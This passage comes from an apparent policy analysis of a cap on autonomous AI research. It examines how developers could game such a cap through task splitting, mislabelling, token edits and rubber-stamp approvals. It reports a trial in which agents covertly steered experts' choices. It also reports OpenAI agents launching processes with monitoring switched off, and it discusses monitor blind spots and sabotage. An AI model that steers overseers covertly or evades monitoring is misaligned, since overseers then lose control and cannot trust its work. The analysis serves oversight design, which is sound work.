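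Splitting is also hard to detect. Ivars and Olave Cruz looked for contracts of the same type, with similar values and durations, that one buyer had issued within seven days. They call this method naive because a careful buyer could vary the values or spread the contracts over the year. Detection would be harder under a share cap, because every split of an assisted task lowers the autonomous share, whatever the size of the pieces. Economists could see the Czech manipulation as a spike just below the threshold, but under a share cap there would be no particular size at which to look for one. A regulator would need records from before the cap to see whether assisted tasks had become smaller.

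Manipulation can have benign results. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial manipulation below the thresholds for Italian public works. It reduced the number of bidders but improved several other outcomes. Some officials may have been avoiding a procedure that did not suit their project. Similarly, a developer that bundled hundreds of tiny agent tasks might be correcting a misleading count. But the developer would decide which corrections were reasonable, and it would have little reason to make any that raised its reported share.

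### Whether fixed weights would help

One response is to weight tasks by size, for example by the number of days a skilled researcher would need without AI. A two-day task would then still count for two days in total after being split, and three one-day tasks would still count for three days after being bundled. Fifty tasks of five minutes each would add about half a day. If the firm's original tasks took a day each, adding them would lower its share only from 30% to 29.9%.

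But someone would have to set the weights. The developer knows the work best, but it would have an incentive to overstate the weights of assisted tasks and understate those of AI-led ones. Colombian buyers also estimated the value of their own contracts, and many of the estimates fell just below the threshold. The firm with a hundred tasks would not need to exaggerate much. If it overstated the weights of assisted tasks by 27% and understated those of AI-led tasks by 27%, it would report 21.9 / 110.8, or 19.8%. An auditor could hardly call errors of that size implausible, especially for work that no person has done by hand.

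A government body could instead publish a table of weights. This could perhaps be the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which Pistillo and colleagues would put in charge of their proposed transparency standard. But if the table counted every debugging task as half a day, a firm could split one debugging job into two and record a full day. The table could instead fix the weight of debugging as a whole, for example at 15% of all research. The firm could then split tasks within the category. If AI led three debugging tasks and assisted with seven, splitting each of the seven in two would lower the category's AI-led share from 30% to 17.6%.

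The table would also go out of date as agents changed the work. If people moved from writing code to checking experiments, weights from 2026 could overweight coding and underweight checking. Size also doesn't always reflect importance. The CJEU noted that even a small project can have significant effects in a sensitive place, and that Ireland could have set different thresholds according to a project's nature or location. A cap could likewise give extra weight to consequential decisions, but existing lists of research tasks may omit some of them. Epoch AI's list includes committing large amounts of computing power to a project but, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, not relaxing the monitoring of agents.

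Tasks could also be weighted by computing power, and Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how developers distribute it. Dividing a training run into two tickets doesn't change how much computing power it uses, but a few large runs could dominate the total. If people closely directed one run that used 80% of the computing power, agents could lead all the other research and the firm would still report an AI share of only 20%.

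The most promising option is probably for outside assessors to estimate the size of a random sample of tasks without being told who led them. Developers then couldn't choose their own weights, and splitting tasks would gain them little as long as the assessors recognised the pieces of a larger job. This would be expensive, and the assessors would still depend partly on the developer's description of each task. Accurate weights also wouldn't reveal closed loops. All tasks in the ten-line example are the same size, so the weighted share is 20% whether agents lead two tasks in every line or run two lines from start to finish.

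## How could autonomous work be relabelled as assisted work?

The share would be wrong if the developer mislabelled who led the work, even if assessors sized every task correctly. The firm with 30 AI-led tasks and 70 assisted ones could call ten of the AI-led tasks "assisted" and report a share of exactly 20%, without changing the number or size of its tasks.

The further a firm exceeds the cap, the larger the fraction of its AI-led work it has to mislabel as assisted. If the true AI-led share of its research is *T* and the cap is *k*, that fraction is (*T* − *k*) / *T*. Under a 20% cap, a firm at 30% has to mislabel a third of its AI-led tasks, compared with 60% for a firm at 50% and 78% for a firm at 90%.

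### The border between AL3 and AL4

Epoch AI says a person "makes calls" at AL3 and "course-corrects" at AL4, but these can be the same action. For example, a researcher who tells an agent to switch to another dataset is making a call if we think the researcher is in charge, but correcting the agent's course if we think the agent is. Epoch AI doesn't specify how many corrections add up to close direction, or whether completing "most of the task" means most of the hours, the steps or the decisions.

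Pistillo and colleagues interpret AL4 as plausibly meaning that people no longer have to make "granular decisions" on the way to a goal. That suggests separating assisted from autonomous work by checking who made the detailed choices. But a firm could get autonomous work counted as assisted by leaving people a few detailed choices that hardly matter.

Developers could also exploit the ambiguity of the word "direction". Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of a project in which agents designed every experiment and "[d]irection-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". Choosing a broad direction is much like making a high-level request, so this project looks like AL4. But if a reporting form had a box for "directed by a researcher", Anthropic could truthfully tick it.

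Well-informed people can also disagree about which side of a line a developer is on. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That threshold is different from the border between AL3 and AL4, but it is similarly hard to tell whether a developer has crossed either one. A firm that chose the convenient label in every borderline case could defend each choice as an honest judgement.

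### One experiment, from request to merged code

As an example of AI-led work, suppose a researcher asks an agent to test whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data makes a small model better at mathematics. The agent plans to train three models on the filtered data and three on the original data, then compare their scores. It writes the filter, starts the training runs, fixes a crash overnight and analyses the results. The models trained on the filtered data score better, so the agent opens a pull request to add the filter to the main codebase. The researcher reads a summary and approves the pull request.

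Suppose the agent pauses after writing the plan, and the researcher changes "three models" to "four models". The records now show that a person revised the design of the experiment, though the edit took a minute and probably won't affect the conclusion. Another short edit might change the conclusion, for example if the researcher noticed that some of the test questions were in the training data and replaced the test. Both edits could appear in the records as one changed line.

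The agent could also offer the researcher a choice. It might propose three cut-offs for how similar two documents must be before the filter removes one, and recommend the middle cut-off. The researcher then makes the decision, but the agent chose the options and may have left out a better experiment altogether. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's agent had a hidden assignment to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The result doesn't show how often researchers defer to an agent with no such assignment, but it suggests that whoever prepares the options has a lot of influence over the choice.

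AL3 also involves joining the pieces together. The firm could have one agent build the filter and another run the comparison, with the researcher passing a file between them. The researcher could then sign the report and the pull request as their author. A signature makes someone answerable for the work, but it isn't evidence that they directed it. The firm might not need anyone to sign, since it could configure its software to submit agents' code under the name of whoever started them.

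If each of these four acts took five minutes, they would add 20 minutes to a task, and relabelling ten tasks a year would take a little over three hours. Closely directing the same tasks might take a researcher several days. The delay caused by token contributions would probably matter more than the time spent on them, because an agent that pauses at night may have to wait until morning. A firm could reduce the delay by scheduling the pauses for working hours.

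A rule requiring a minimum number of edits or minutes of human work wouldn't measure how much the human contributed. An experienced researcher can save a month of work with one sentence, while someone else can spend an hour improving only the wording of a plan. Anthropic's index doesn't use such a minimum, but it draws on documents that staff write, so a note that "we revised the plan and chose the cut-off" could affect the grade even if the revision was trivial.

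### Relabelling work by its purpose

A cap on AI research also needs a definition of AI research. If that definition left out product engineering, maintenance or safety work, a developer could remove an AI-led task from the count by changing its stated purpose. It could also lower the autonomous share by counting assisted work from elsewhere in the company as AI research.

| What the firm relabels | AI-led tasks counted | Assisted tasks counted | Reported share |
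|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Ten AI-led tasks as assisted | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Thirteen AI-led research tasks as product, maintenance or safety work | 17 | 70 | 19.5% |
| Fifty assisted product tasks as research | 30 | 120 | 20% |

Many tasks have more than one purpose. Code that makes a finished model answer faster improves the product, but it also speeds up any experiment in which models generate a lot of text. Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks includes keeping a cluster of chips working, which sounds like maintenance. A method for catching models that cheat on their training tasks is safety research, and it may also make the next model more capable. An accurate label can also become misleading later, for instance if one team builds a tool for customers and another team then uses it in training.

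Such lines are also hard to draw in the wider debate. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson considers how to tell routine AI development from AI that truly improves itself.

Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much purpose labels could change the AI-led share. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the company's three measurements, reports that in one week of July 2026 safety research used 6% of the computing power for AI research and 12% of the computing power for AI-led research. If, for illustration, the same proportions applied to tasks, leaving out safety work would lower Anthropic's AI-led share from 26% to about 24.3% (22.9 / 94). To reach 20%, the company would also have to relabel as safety work AI-led tasks equal to about 5% of all its tasks.

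That would almost double the amount of safety work, from 6 to 11 tasks in every hundred. A regulator might notice the increase, but it could also be real. The proportions measured by tasks probably differ from those measured by computing power, since IT之家 reports that Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models.

According to Park, outsiders could check purpose labels only if Anthropic published its category definitions and someone reran the classifier on a random sample. METR's October assessment was originally going to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped from its scope partway through.

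### How Chinese firms relabelled expenses as research

The last row of the table, where a firm relabels ordinary work as research, has a close precedent in taxation. Under China's InnoCom programme, firms that spent enough of their sales revenue on R&D paid 15% income tax instead of the standard 33% before 2008 and 25% afterwards. From 2008, firms had to spend at least 6% of sales on R&D if their sales were below 50 million yuan, 4% if they were between 50 and 200 million, and 3% if they were higher.

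Economists call such a threshold a notch, because crossing it changes the tax rate on all of a firm's profits. A large firm had to spend at least 3% of its sales on R&D to qualify for the lower rate, so one that spent 2.9% got nothing. A 20% cap on autonomous research would create a similar jump, since a firm that went from 20% to 20.1% would no longer comply.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. They looked for "bunching", an unusual concentration of firms at a threshold. They sorted firms into narrow bands by R&D spending as a share of sales and counted the firms in each band. Without the tax cut, the counts should change smoothly from one band to the next, so they fitted a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold and extended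 it through the bands nearby. The curve estimates how many firms would have been in each band without the tax cut. If firms moved up to qualify, there will be fewer firms than the curve predicts just below the threshold and more at or just above it.

Small firms bunched only at 6%, medium firms only at 4% and large firms only at 3%, so coincidence is unlikely. Before 2008, large foreign-owned firms had other tax advantages and showed no clear bunching. After the reform removed those advantages, they bunched at 3% too. In the affected bands, the programme raised reported R&D in 2011 by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium firms and 10% for small ones.

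Bunching alone doesn't show whether firms did more research or relabelled other expenses. To tell the two apart, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese accounting classes R&D as an administrative expense, alongside managers' salaries, travel and office equipment. Suppose a firm with sales of 300 million yuan needs 9 million of R&D to reach the threshold, but has only 7 million, plus 20 million of other administrative expenses. If it relabels 2 million of travel as research, its reported R&D rises to 9 million and its other administrative expenses fall to 18 million. If many firms do this, other administrative expenses should be unusually low among firms that have just reached the threshold.

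Other administrative expenses dropped at the threshold by 0.8% of sales for large firms, about a quarter of the R&D those firms needed to qualify. The drop was 1.3% for medium firms and 1.4% for small ones. Chen and colleagues found no such drop when they tested each group at the other groups' thresholds, and no sign that firms had manipulated their sales figures.

They use a model of how firms choose between real research and relabelling to estimate that relabelling made up 24.2% of all reported R&D on average. Its share of the *rise* in reported R&D was probably larger, since firms in the model have no reason to relabel unless it gets them the tax cut. In the invented example, 24.2% of the 9 million reported is about 2.2 million. If the firm would have spent 6 million on R&D without the programme, its reported R&D rose by 3 million, and relabelling accounts for 73% of that rise.

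The estimate depends on treating the drop in other expenses as relabelling. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may have really moved money from administration to research, or started recording research they had overlooked.

### How far the comparison holds

A share cap would share the features of InnoCom that made relabelling attractive. Under both, a firm has to get a ratio onto the right side of a sharp threshold, and it sorts its own activities into neighbouring categories. Chinese tax officials could compare purchases with suppliers' invoices, which made it hard to invent expenses. But Chen and colleagues say that administrative expenses are easy to shift between categories, and that a single audit may not reveal the shift. Similarly, an auditor could easily confirm that an experiment took place but might still not know whether a person or an AI led it.

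In Chen and colleagues' model, a firm that does more real research is less likely to get caught relabelling other things as research. A developer with a lot of truly assisted work could likewise hide a few AI-led tasks in it.

The bunching method wouldn't help much, however, because only a handful of developers train frontier models. If three of them reported 19%, nobody could fit a meaningful curve to the results. InnoCom was also voluntary, and Chen and colleagues estimate that 50% to 64% of the large firms that could have taken part chose not to, partly because of the programme's other requirements. Developers couldn't opt out of a legal cap, so more of them might have a reason to game it.

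Auditors could examine AI developers much more closely, though, because there are few of them. Chen and colleagues argue that concentrating enforcement on fewer firms makes relabelling more costly than under a tax credit open to everyone. But the 24.2% estimate comes from InnoCom, where applicants already had to undergo a special audit.

The test based on administrative expenses might transfer better than the bunching method. Human direction takes time, so a rise in assisted work should normally come with a rise in the hours people spend on it. Suppose an AI-led task needs one hour of a researcher's time and an assisted task needs eight. The firm with 30 AI-led tasks and 70 assisted ones would use 30 + 560 = 590 hours. If people really began directing ten of the AI-led tasks, it would use 20 + 640 = 660. If the firm reported a 20% share but still used 590 hours, it would be 70 hours short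 of that total, which might mean it had only relabelled the ten tasks.

This test would work only if the records of people's time were reliable. The firm could pad the timesheets, or it could say that better agents had reduced the time each assisted task takes, which might well be true.

### What agent logs can and cannot prove

Agents usually leave far more detailed records than office expenses do. A log can contain every instruction, command and change to a file, which might let an auditor look up who led each task. The volume of logs needn't prevent this. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 to see how often its monitors blocked them, according to IT之家. Separately, Anthropic classified the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, by the kind of work, who was doing it and whether it succeeded. Epoch AI suggests sorting developers' internal logs into uses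 such as "deciding what experiment to run next", which is close to what a regulator would want to know.

Logs are most useful for disproving a label. If nobody typed anything between the first request and the final approval, the firm will struggle to argue that a person closely directed the work. An auditor could also see that a researcher edited a 2,000-word plan four seconds after it appeared, which is too soon to have read it.

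But a log shows who typed an instruction, and that person may not have made the decision. Two researchers might both tell an agent to use the middle cut-off, one after spending the morning comparing the three options on paper and the other after accepting the agent's recommendation without thinking. Their log entries would be identical. A long pause before the instruction wouldn't show that the researcher had considered the options, because researchers often leave one agent waiting while they work with another. Some researchers might also paste in instructions written by a chatbot, which the log would still attribute to a person.

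Logs can also make assisted work look autonomous. Suppose a team spends two days designing an experiment at a whiteboard, then gives the agent the finished design in one long request, and the agent works alone for the rest of the week. The log looks like AL4, although people made nearly all the important decisions. An auditor who relied on the log would penalise the team for planning carefully, but accepting "we decided it in a meeting" as an explanation would give every firm an excuse that is hard to check.

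Auditors may also be unable to see everything. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring figures cover only its most-used internal platform. Even access to internal evidence doesn't guarantee a clear answer, as METR found in its October assessment of Anthropic.

An auditor could also use the logs to rerun part of the work. In the experiment on near-duplicate documents, the auditor could restart the agent from just before the researcher changed three models to four, and leave out that change. If the agent still recommends the filter in nine reruns out of ten, the edit probably made little difference. However, rerunning large training runs would be very expensive, and a good researcher will often make the same choice as a good agent. The firm could also have people choose between options that lead to different code but the same research result. Judging whether the difference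 mattered would then require someone who understands the research.

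## When does human approval become a rubber stamp?

An approval is a rubber stamp when the person hasn't examined the work closely enough for their review to change the outcome. If the rule accepted approvals as evidence of human involvement, a firm could make AI-led work look assisted by having someone click "approve", without staging any edits.

On Epoch AI's scale, work stays at AL4 when a person only supervises and approves it, so a cap covering AL4 and above should still count it as autonomous. But depending on how the rule is worded, approvals could lower the reported share. If the cap covered only AL5, where nobody approves anything, one approval per task might be enough to exempt the work. If it also covered AL4, a regulator might accept that a person closely directed a task if they had separately approved the plan, the code and the analysis. The firm with 30 AI-led tasks and 70 assisted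 ones would then need 30 approvals, three for each of ten tasks, to report 20% instead of 30%.

### Why counting approvals doesn't work

Batch approval means approving many pieces of AI work with a single action. Suppose agents open 40 pull requests overnight. One researcher spends six hours reading them before approving them all at once, while another approves them all without reading any. The system records 40 approvals by a qualified person in both cases.

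The times of the approvals can't establish whether anyone read the work. If a researcher approves 40 changes in the same second, they were clearly approved as a batch, but the researcher may have read them all beforehand. Someone could also spread the approvals over a day, which looks more careful, without reading any of the changes. A firm can also approve work in batches without a list of separate items. It could put 40 changes into one pull request, ask a manager to approve a one-page summary of a week's work, or have someone sign a standing instruction to merge whatever passes the tests.

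The difference between real approval and a rubber stamp matters for any rule that relies on human approval. In 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, issued a statement that no AI system should be able to improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They also cite Google's 2026 statement that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. That statement would be true whether the engineers studied every line or only glanced at the titles.

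### How much time each change gets

An average review time is easy to calculate:

time per change = reviewer-hours / number of changes

If agents produce 10,000 changes a week and a firm has 1,000 hours of reviewers' time, reviewers can spend an average of 6 minutes on each change. If the agents produce ten times as many changes and the firm hires no more reviewers, that falls to 36 seconds. To keep the 6 minutes, the firm would need 10,000 hours a week, which is 250 full-time reviewers instead of 25.

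Six minutes is enough time to review a corrected typo but far too little for a new training method, so the average review time doesn't show that any particular review was poor. But a firm with 25 reviewers and 100,000 changes a week can't plausibly claim that people carefully reviewed most of them.

Measured growth has been less than tenfold, at least outside the frontier companies. Bodkin and colleagues found that regular contributors to open-source AI projects submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. If reviewers' hours had stayed the same, reviewers who once spent 6 minutes on a given amount of code would now have about 2.

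Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly made much faster decisions. Many US states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 ProPublica investigation, reported that Cigna's software picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and that doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 30,000 hours at 6 minutes per claim.

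Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for routine services and doesn't deny anyone care, because it takes place after treatment. The doctors may have had little to add to a simple comparison of codes, but then their signatures weren't providing the medical judgement people would expect. A developer facing a cap could similarly defend a batch of approvals by saying the changes were routine, and it might be right about most of them.

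### What reviewers do in open-source AI projects

No frontier developer publishes figures on how carefully its staff review agents' code. Open-source projects are a partial substitute because their pull requests are public. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 repositories (collections of code) from 224 organisations on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The projects merged about 54,000 to 162,000 pull requests per quarter.

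The researchers looked for traces that AI tools leave behind, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author, an account belonging to a coding agent, or a standard prefix in a branch name. They found these traces in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. The true figure is probably higher, because many tools leave no traces and some ways of merging code erase them.

Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter into a separate group, whether or not the accounts showed signs of AI use. They describe these accounts as using automation tools, but they did not examine what the pull requests contained, so some accounts may run simple scripts instead of AI agents.

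A merged pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author had submitted a formal review within eight weeks. The review rates depend heavily on how the projects are weighted:

| Type of pull request | Early 2024, weighted by pull requests | June 2026, weighted by pull requests | June 2026, weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 78% |
| Detected AI use | None found | 71% | 78% |
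| Very high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 44% |

When every pull request counts equally, people reviewed around 80% of the changes without detected AI use throughout the period. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, and it fell below 30% for very high-volume accounts. The gap between AI and non-AI changes disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors.

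Suppose two projects have ten contributors each. One merges 100 changes and reviews 90% of them, while the other merges 900 and reviews 20%. Together they review 270 of 1,000 changes, or 27%, but the average weighted by contributors is 55% because both projects count equally.

The lower review rate for AI changes seems to come from projects that merge many of them and review few. A typical contributor's project reviews AI code about as often as other code. The weighted figures are therefore a better guide to whether AI use makes reviewers careless, but a regulator who wanted to know how much work is merged without review would need the unweighted ones.

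Much of the drop below 30% for high-volume accounts reflects projects that became active later in the study. Among the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, the rate was higher, with a quarterly median of 40% and a June 2026 figure of 44%. High-volume accounts still grew from 4.7% of merged pull requests in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

A review rate has the same weakness as a count of approvals, because a formal review can be a single click. Bodkin and colleagues therefore also counted the comments that reviewers attached to particular lines of code. In early 2024, reviewed changes without detected AI use received 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate was 46% of that level for changes without detected AI use and 36% for changes with it.

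Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. But their figures also imply that changes got much longer. The average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, and the average one with AI use had about 770. Comments per change fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1 in both groups, so reviewers were spreading nearly as many comments over far more code. Some of the extra lines may not need comments, because the count includes automatically generated files. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved or that an AI reviewer had already caught the obvious mistakes.

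Open-source volunteers may also have less time to review code than employees of frontier companies, and a company can discuss a change in a meeting that leaves no review comments. The data suggest that review is becoming less thorough as the volume of code grows, but they don't measure how often engineers at Anthropic or Google approve code without reading it.

### When people pay attention and the agent still decides

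Giving reviewers more time wouldn't necessarily make the decision their own. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reports a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their agent covertly favoured. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who were all at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, ran the trial. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents it as a test of the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions.

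The participants, 50 professionals who specialise in working out causes from data, worked with Claude Code for about an hour. Their task was to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then to recommend expanding or ending it. This required four analytical decisions, each with two defensible answers. For example, they could measure a farm's output by its crop per hectare or by its yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

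For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* ("Experts follow the agent without noticing", 2026), from the German news site KIberblick, hidden instructions required the agent to argue honestly, leave the data alone and abandon that answer if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know the agent had an assigned preference.

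The analysts matched the coin flips 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agents had had no influence. Having an agent support an option rather than oppose it made an analyst 72 percentage points more likely to choose it (86 − 14). Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. The agent's preference there moved the result by 17 points, which could fairly easily have happened by chance (p = 0.069). However, the four earlier decisions had already shaped the estimates. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agents' assigned preferences on those four decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

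More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* ("AI quietly leads experts astray", 2026) reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect.

The trial was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but these weaknesses are unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points. More importantly, both answers to each question were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. An analyst might well have resisted a bad suggestion. The agent may also have persuaded people with good arguments, as we'd want a colleague to do.

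A cap on autonomous work would depend on who made the decisions, and the records would be misleading about that. Coin flips settled most of the decisions, but the records would show 50 experts making four decisions each in close collaboration with an agent, which looks like AL3. A reviewer who sees only the finished work probably has even less influence, because the agent has already made its choices and written up the reasons for them.

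A smaller study suggests that expertise can help when the work has right and wrong answers. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test, but their solutions were more likely to be invalid. Experts more often broke the task into pieces and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. A firm that rewards its reviewers for speed would discourage that behaviour.

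### Laws that rely on a human decision

European courts have already considered cases where a person formally makes a decision but software largely determines it. EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In one case, a bank refused a loan after receiving the applicant's score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision.

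In December 2023 the CJEU ruled (case C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The CJEU was concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection, because SCHUFA, the credit agency, held the information about the score but could say it had made no decision.

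A share cap could use this approach by measuring how strongly the human decision depended on the agent's recommendation, regardless of who signed it. An auditor couldn't judge this from the acceptance rate alone, because a 98% rate could mean that nobody reads the proposals or that the proposals are excellent. Herdagdelen and colleagues could distinguish influence from agreement because they had assigned the agents' preferences at random. A regulator could hardly do that in a company's real research, although it might be possible on a few low-stakes tasks.

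Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan School of Information, is more sceptical of relying on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies worldwide and found that they mostly require oversight people can't reliably provide. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they often defer to it or override it at the wrong times. Green argues that such policies can make things worse, because a nominal human overseer makes a flawed system seem acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Green would instead require an agency to first justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

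Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue similarly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies tell users to check AI agents' work but rarely give them the tools to do so, and that long use of automation can weaken the skills that checking requires. Unlike Green, they focus on helping the overseer through better-designed agents and better workplace procedures.

Green's argument applies fairly well to a share cap. If a cap counted autonomous work as assisted once a human approved it, the public could think people were in control while the agents carried on as before. The cap could instead count work as autonomous unless the developer had evidence that its reviewers affected the results.

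### What meaningful approval would require

An approver needs time to examine the work, enough information to judge it, and the power to refuse it. A record of refusals would help outsiders to see whether approvers use that power. A firm could fake all four:

| Requirement | Possible evidence | How a firm could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes between opening a change and approving it | Leave dozens of changes open at once |
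| Information | The approver had the code, the raw results and the options the agent rejected | Attach everything, but let people read only the agent's summary |
| Power to refuse | Refused work stays out of the codebase | Resubmit it until somebody approves |
| Record of refusals | A plausible refusal rate, with reasons | Have agents submit poor work for people to refuse |

The time requirement is the easiest to check, at least roughly. If a firm claims 6 minutes of review for each of 100,000 weekly changes, it is claiming 10,000 hours of review a week, which an auditor can compare with the payroll. This wouldn't expose a reviewer who leaves a change open without reading it, but it would expose a firm with only 25 reviewers, since each would have to work 400 hours a week.

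Giving reviewers the right information is harder, because more of it can make their review worse. A reviewer with 6 minutes and 3,000 pages of logs will read the summary. If an agent wrote the summary, it also chose what the reviewer knows about. IT之家 reports two suggestions from the 86% trial. An agent could present the best arguments for both options, or it could ask for the person's opinion before giving its own. Asking first would also leave some evidence of the person's independent opinion, unless they had asked another chatbot.

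Human approval can become a rubber stamp even when reviewers have the power to refuse, because the firm may be able to take a refused change to another reviewer. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of approving a flawed change. If the firm can submit it to three reviewers in turn and needs only one approval, the chance that it gets through is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, even if all three review it honestly. A rule could require the firm to show every reviewer the earlier refusals, but an AI agent could rewrite the change slightly and submit it as new. Managers could also discourage refusals, for instance by judging reviewers on how quickly projects finish.

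A refusal rate means little unless we know how much of the work deserved refusal. If 5% of changes have serious flaws and careful reviewers catch 80% of those, they should refuse about 40 of every 1,000 changes, and a record with no refusals would be very suspicious. If agents improved until only 0.1% of changes had serious flaws, the same reviewers would refuse fewer than one in 1,000 on average, so having no refusals would be normal for careful and careless reviewers alike. Auditors could plant known errors to test whether reviewers are careful.

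Holding reviewers accountable for what they approve might help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But accountability only helps if reviewers have enough time to check carefully. If a firm held a reviewer responsible for changes that each got 36 seconds of review, the main effect would be to determine who gets blamed for mistakes.

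### The case for reviewing selectively

A firm might do better not to have people review every change. Human attention is limited, so the firm could check routine changes with automated tests and save its reviewers for the difficult ones. Even in early 2024, people in the open-source projects merged more than a fifth of ordinary changes without a formal review.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 weekly changes contain serious flaws. If reviewers spend 6 minutes on every change, they might catch 20 of the flawed ones. Now suppose automated checks flag 1,000 changes, including 90 of the flawed ones, and reviewers spend an hour on each flagged change. If they catch 80% of the flawed changes they review, they would catch 72. That is more than three times as many in the same 1,000 hours, even though nobody looks at the other 9,000 changes.

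People can sometimes check an AI's work by reading almost none of it. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need about 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through the 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI's agents generated while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. But a computer can verify the final proof, so mathematicians only have to check that the statement it proves is the right one.

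The 86% trial also gives some reason to rely on agents. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses that people did without AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Analysts with AI took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 without it. If agents make so few serious errors, checking all their work by hand may be a poor use of time.

In the example, selective review beats reading everything only if the checks flag more than 25 of the 100 flawed changes, since reviewers catch 80% of what they see and 80% of 25 is 20, the number they would catch by reading everything. The checks may well flag enough of the changes if the flaws are ordinary bugs. They might not if the flaws are deliberate sabotage by a misaligned agent, because the agent could write changes that pass. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they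 watch, and report that OpenAI's agents have launched processes with monitoring switched off. Much AI research also lacks anything like a proof checker. For example, a change to the training data can pass every software test and still teach a model something harmful.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that human safety reviewers at frontier companies already see less than 0.01% of agent activity. They infer from OpenAI's reports that its systems escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions. Anthropic's monitors flag 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of these transcripts, at most 0.0001% of the total.

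These figures describe how often people check transcripts for signs of dangerous behaviour, not how often they review code. An engineer may carefully read the code from a session whose transcript nobody opens. A low percentage isn't necessarily a problem if the monitors select the right transcripts for people to read, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic said it hadn't extensively evaluated the human review step or the AI summaries that feed into it, and nobody has published a test of human reviewers at either company.

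The queue could also grow quickly in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review and reviewers kept handling 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish. They could presumably work faster in a crisis, but selective review needs some spare capacity to remain sound.

The main problem selective review poses for a share cap is how to count the work nobody examined. Those 9,000 unflagged changes may be safe, but if agents led them, they are still autonomous work. Requiring human approval for every change would encourage the firm to spread its reviewers thinly and rubber-stamp thousands of changes. A better rule would probably let the firm leave changes unreviewed where its checks are good, as long as it doesn't report them as assisted.

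## Could the work be moved to affiliates, contractors or other countries?

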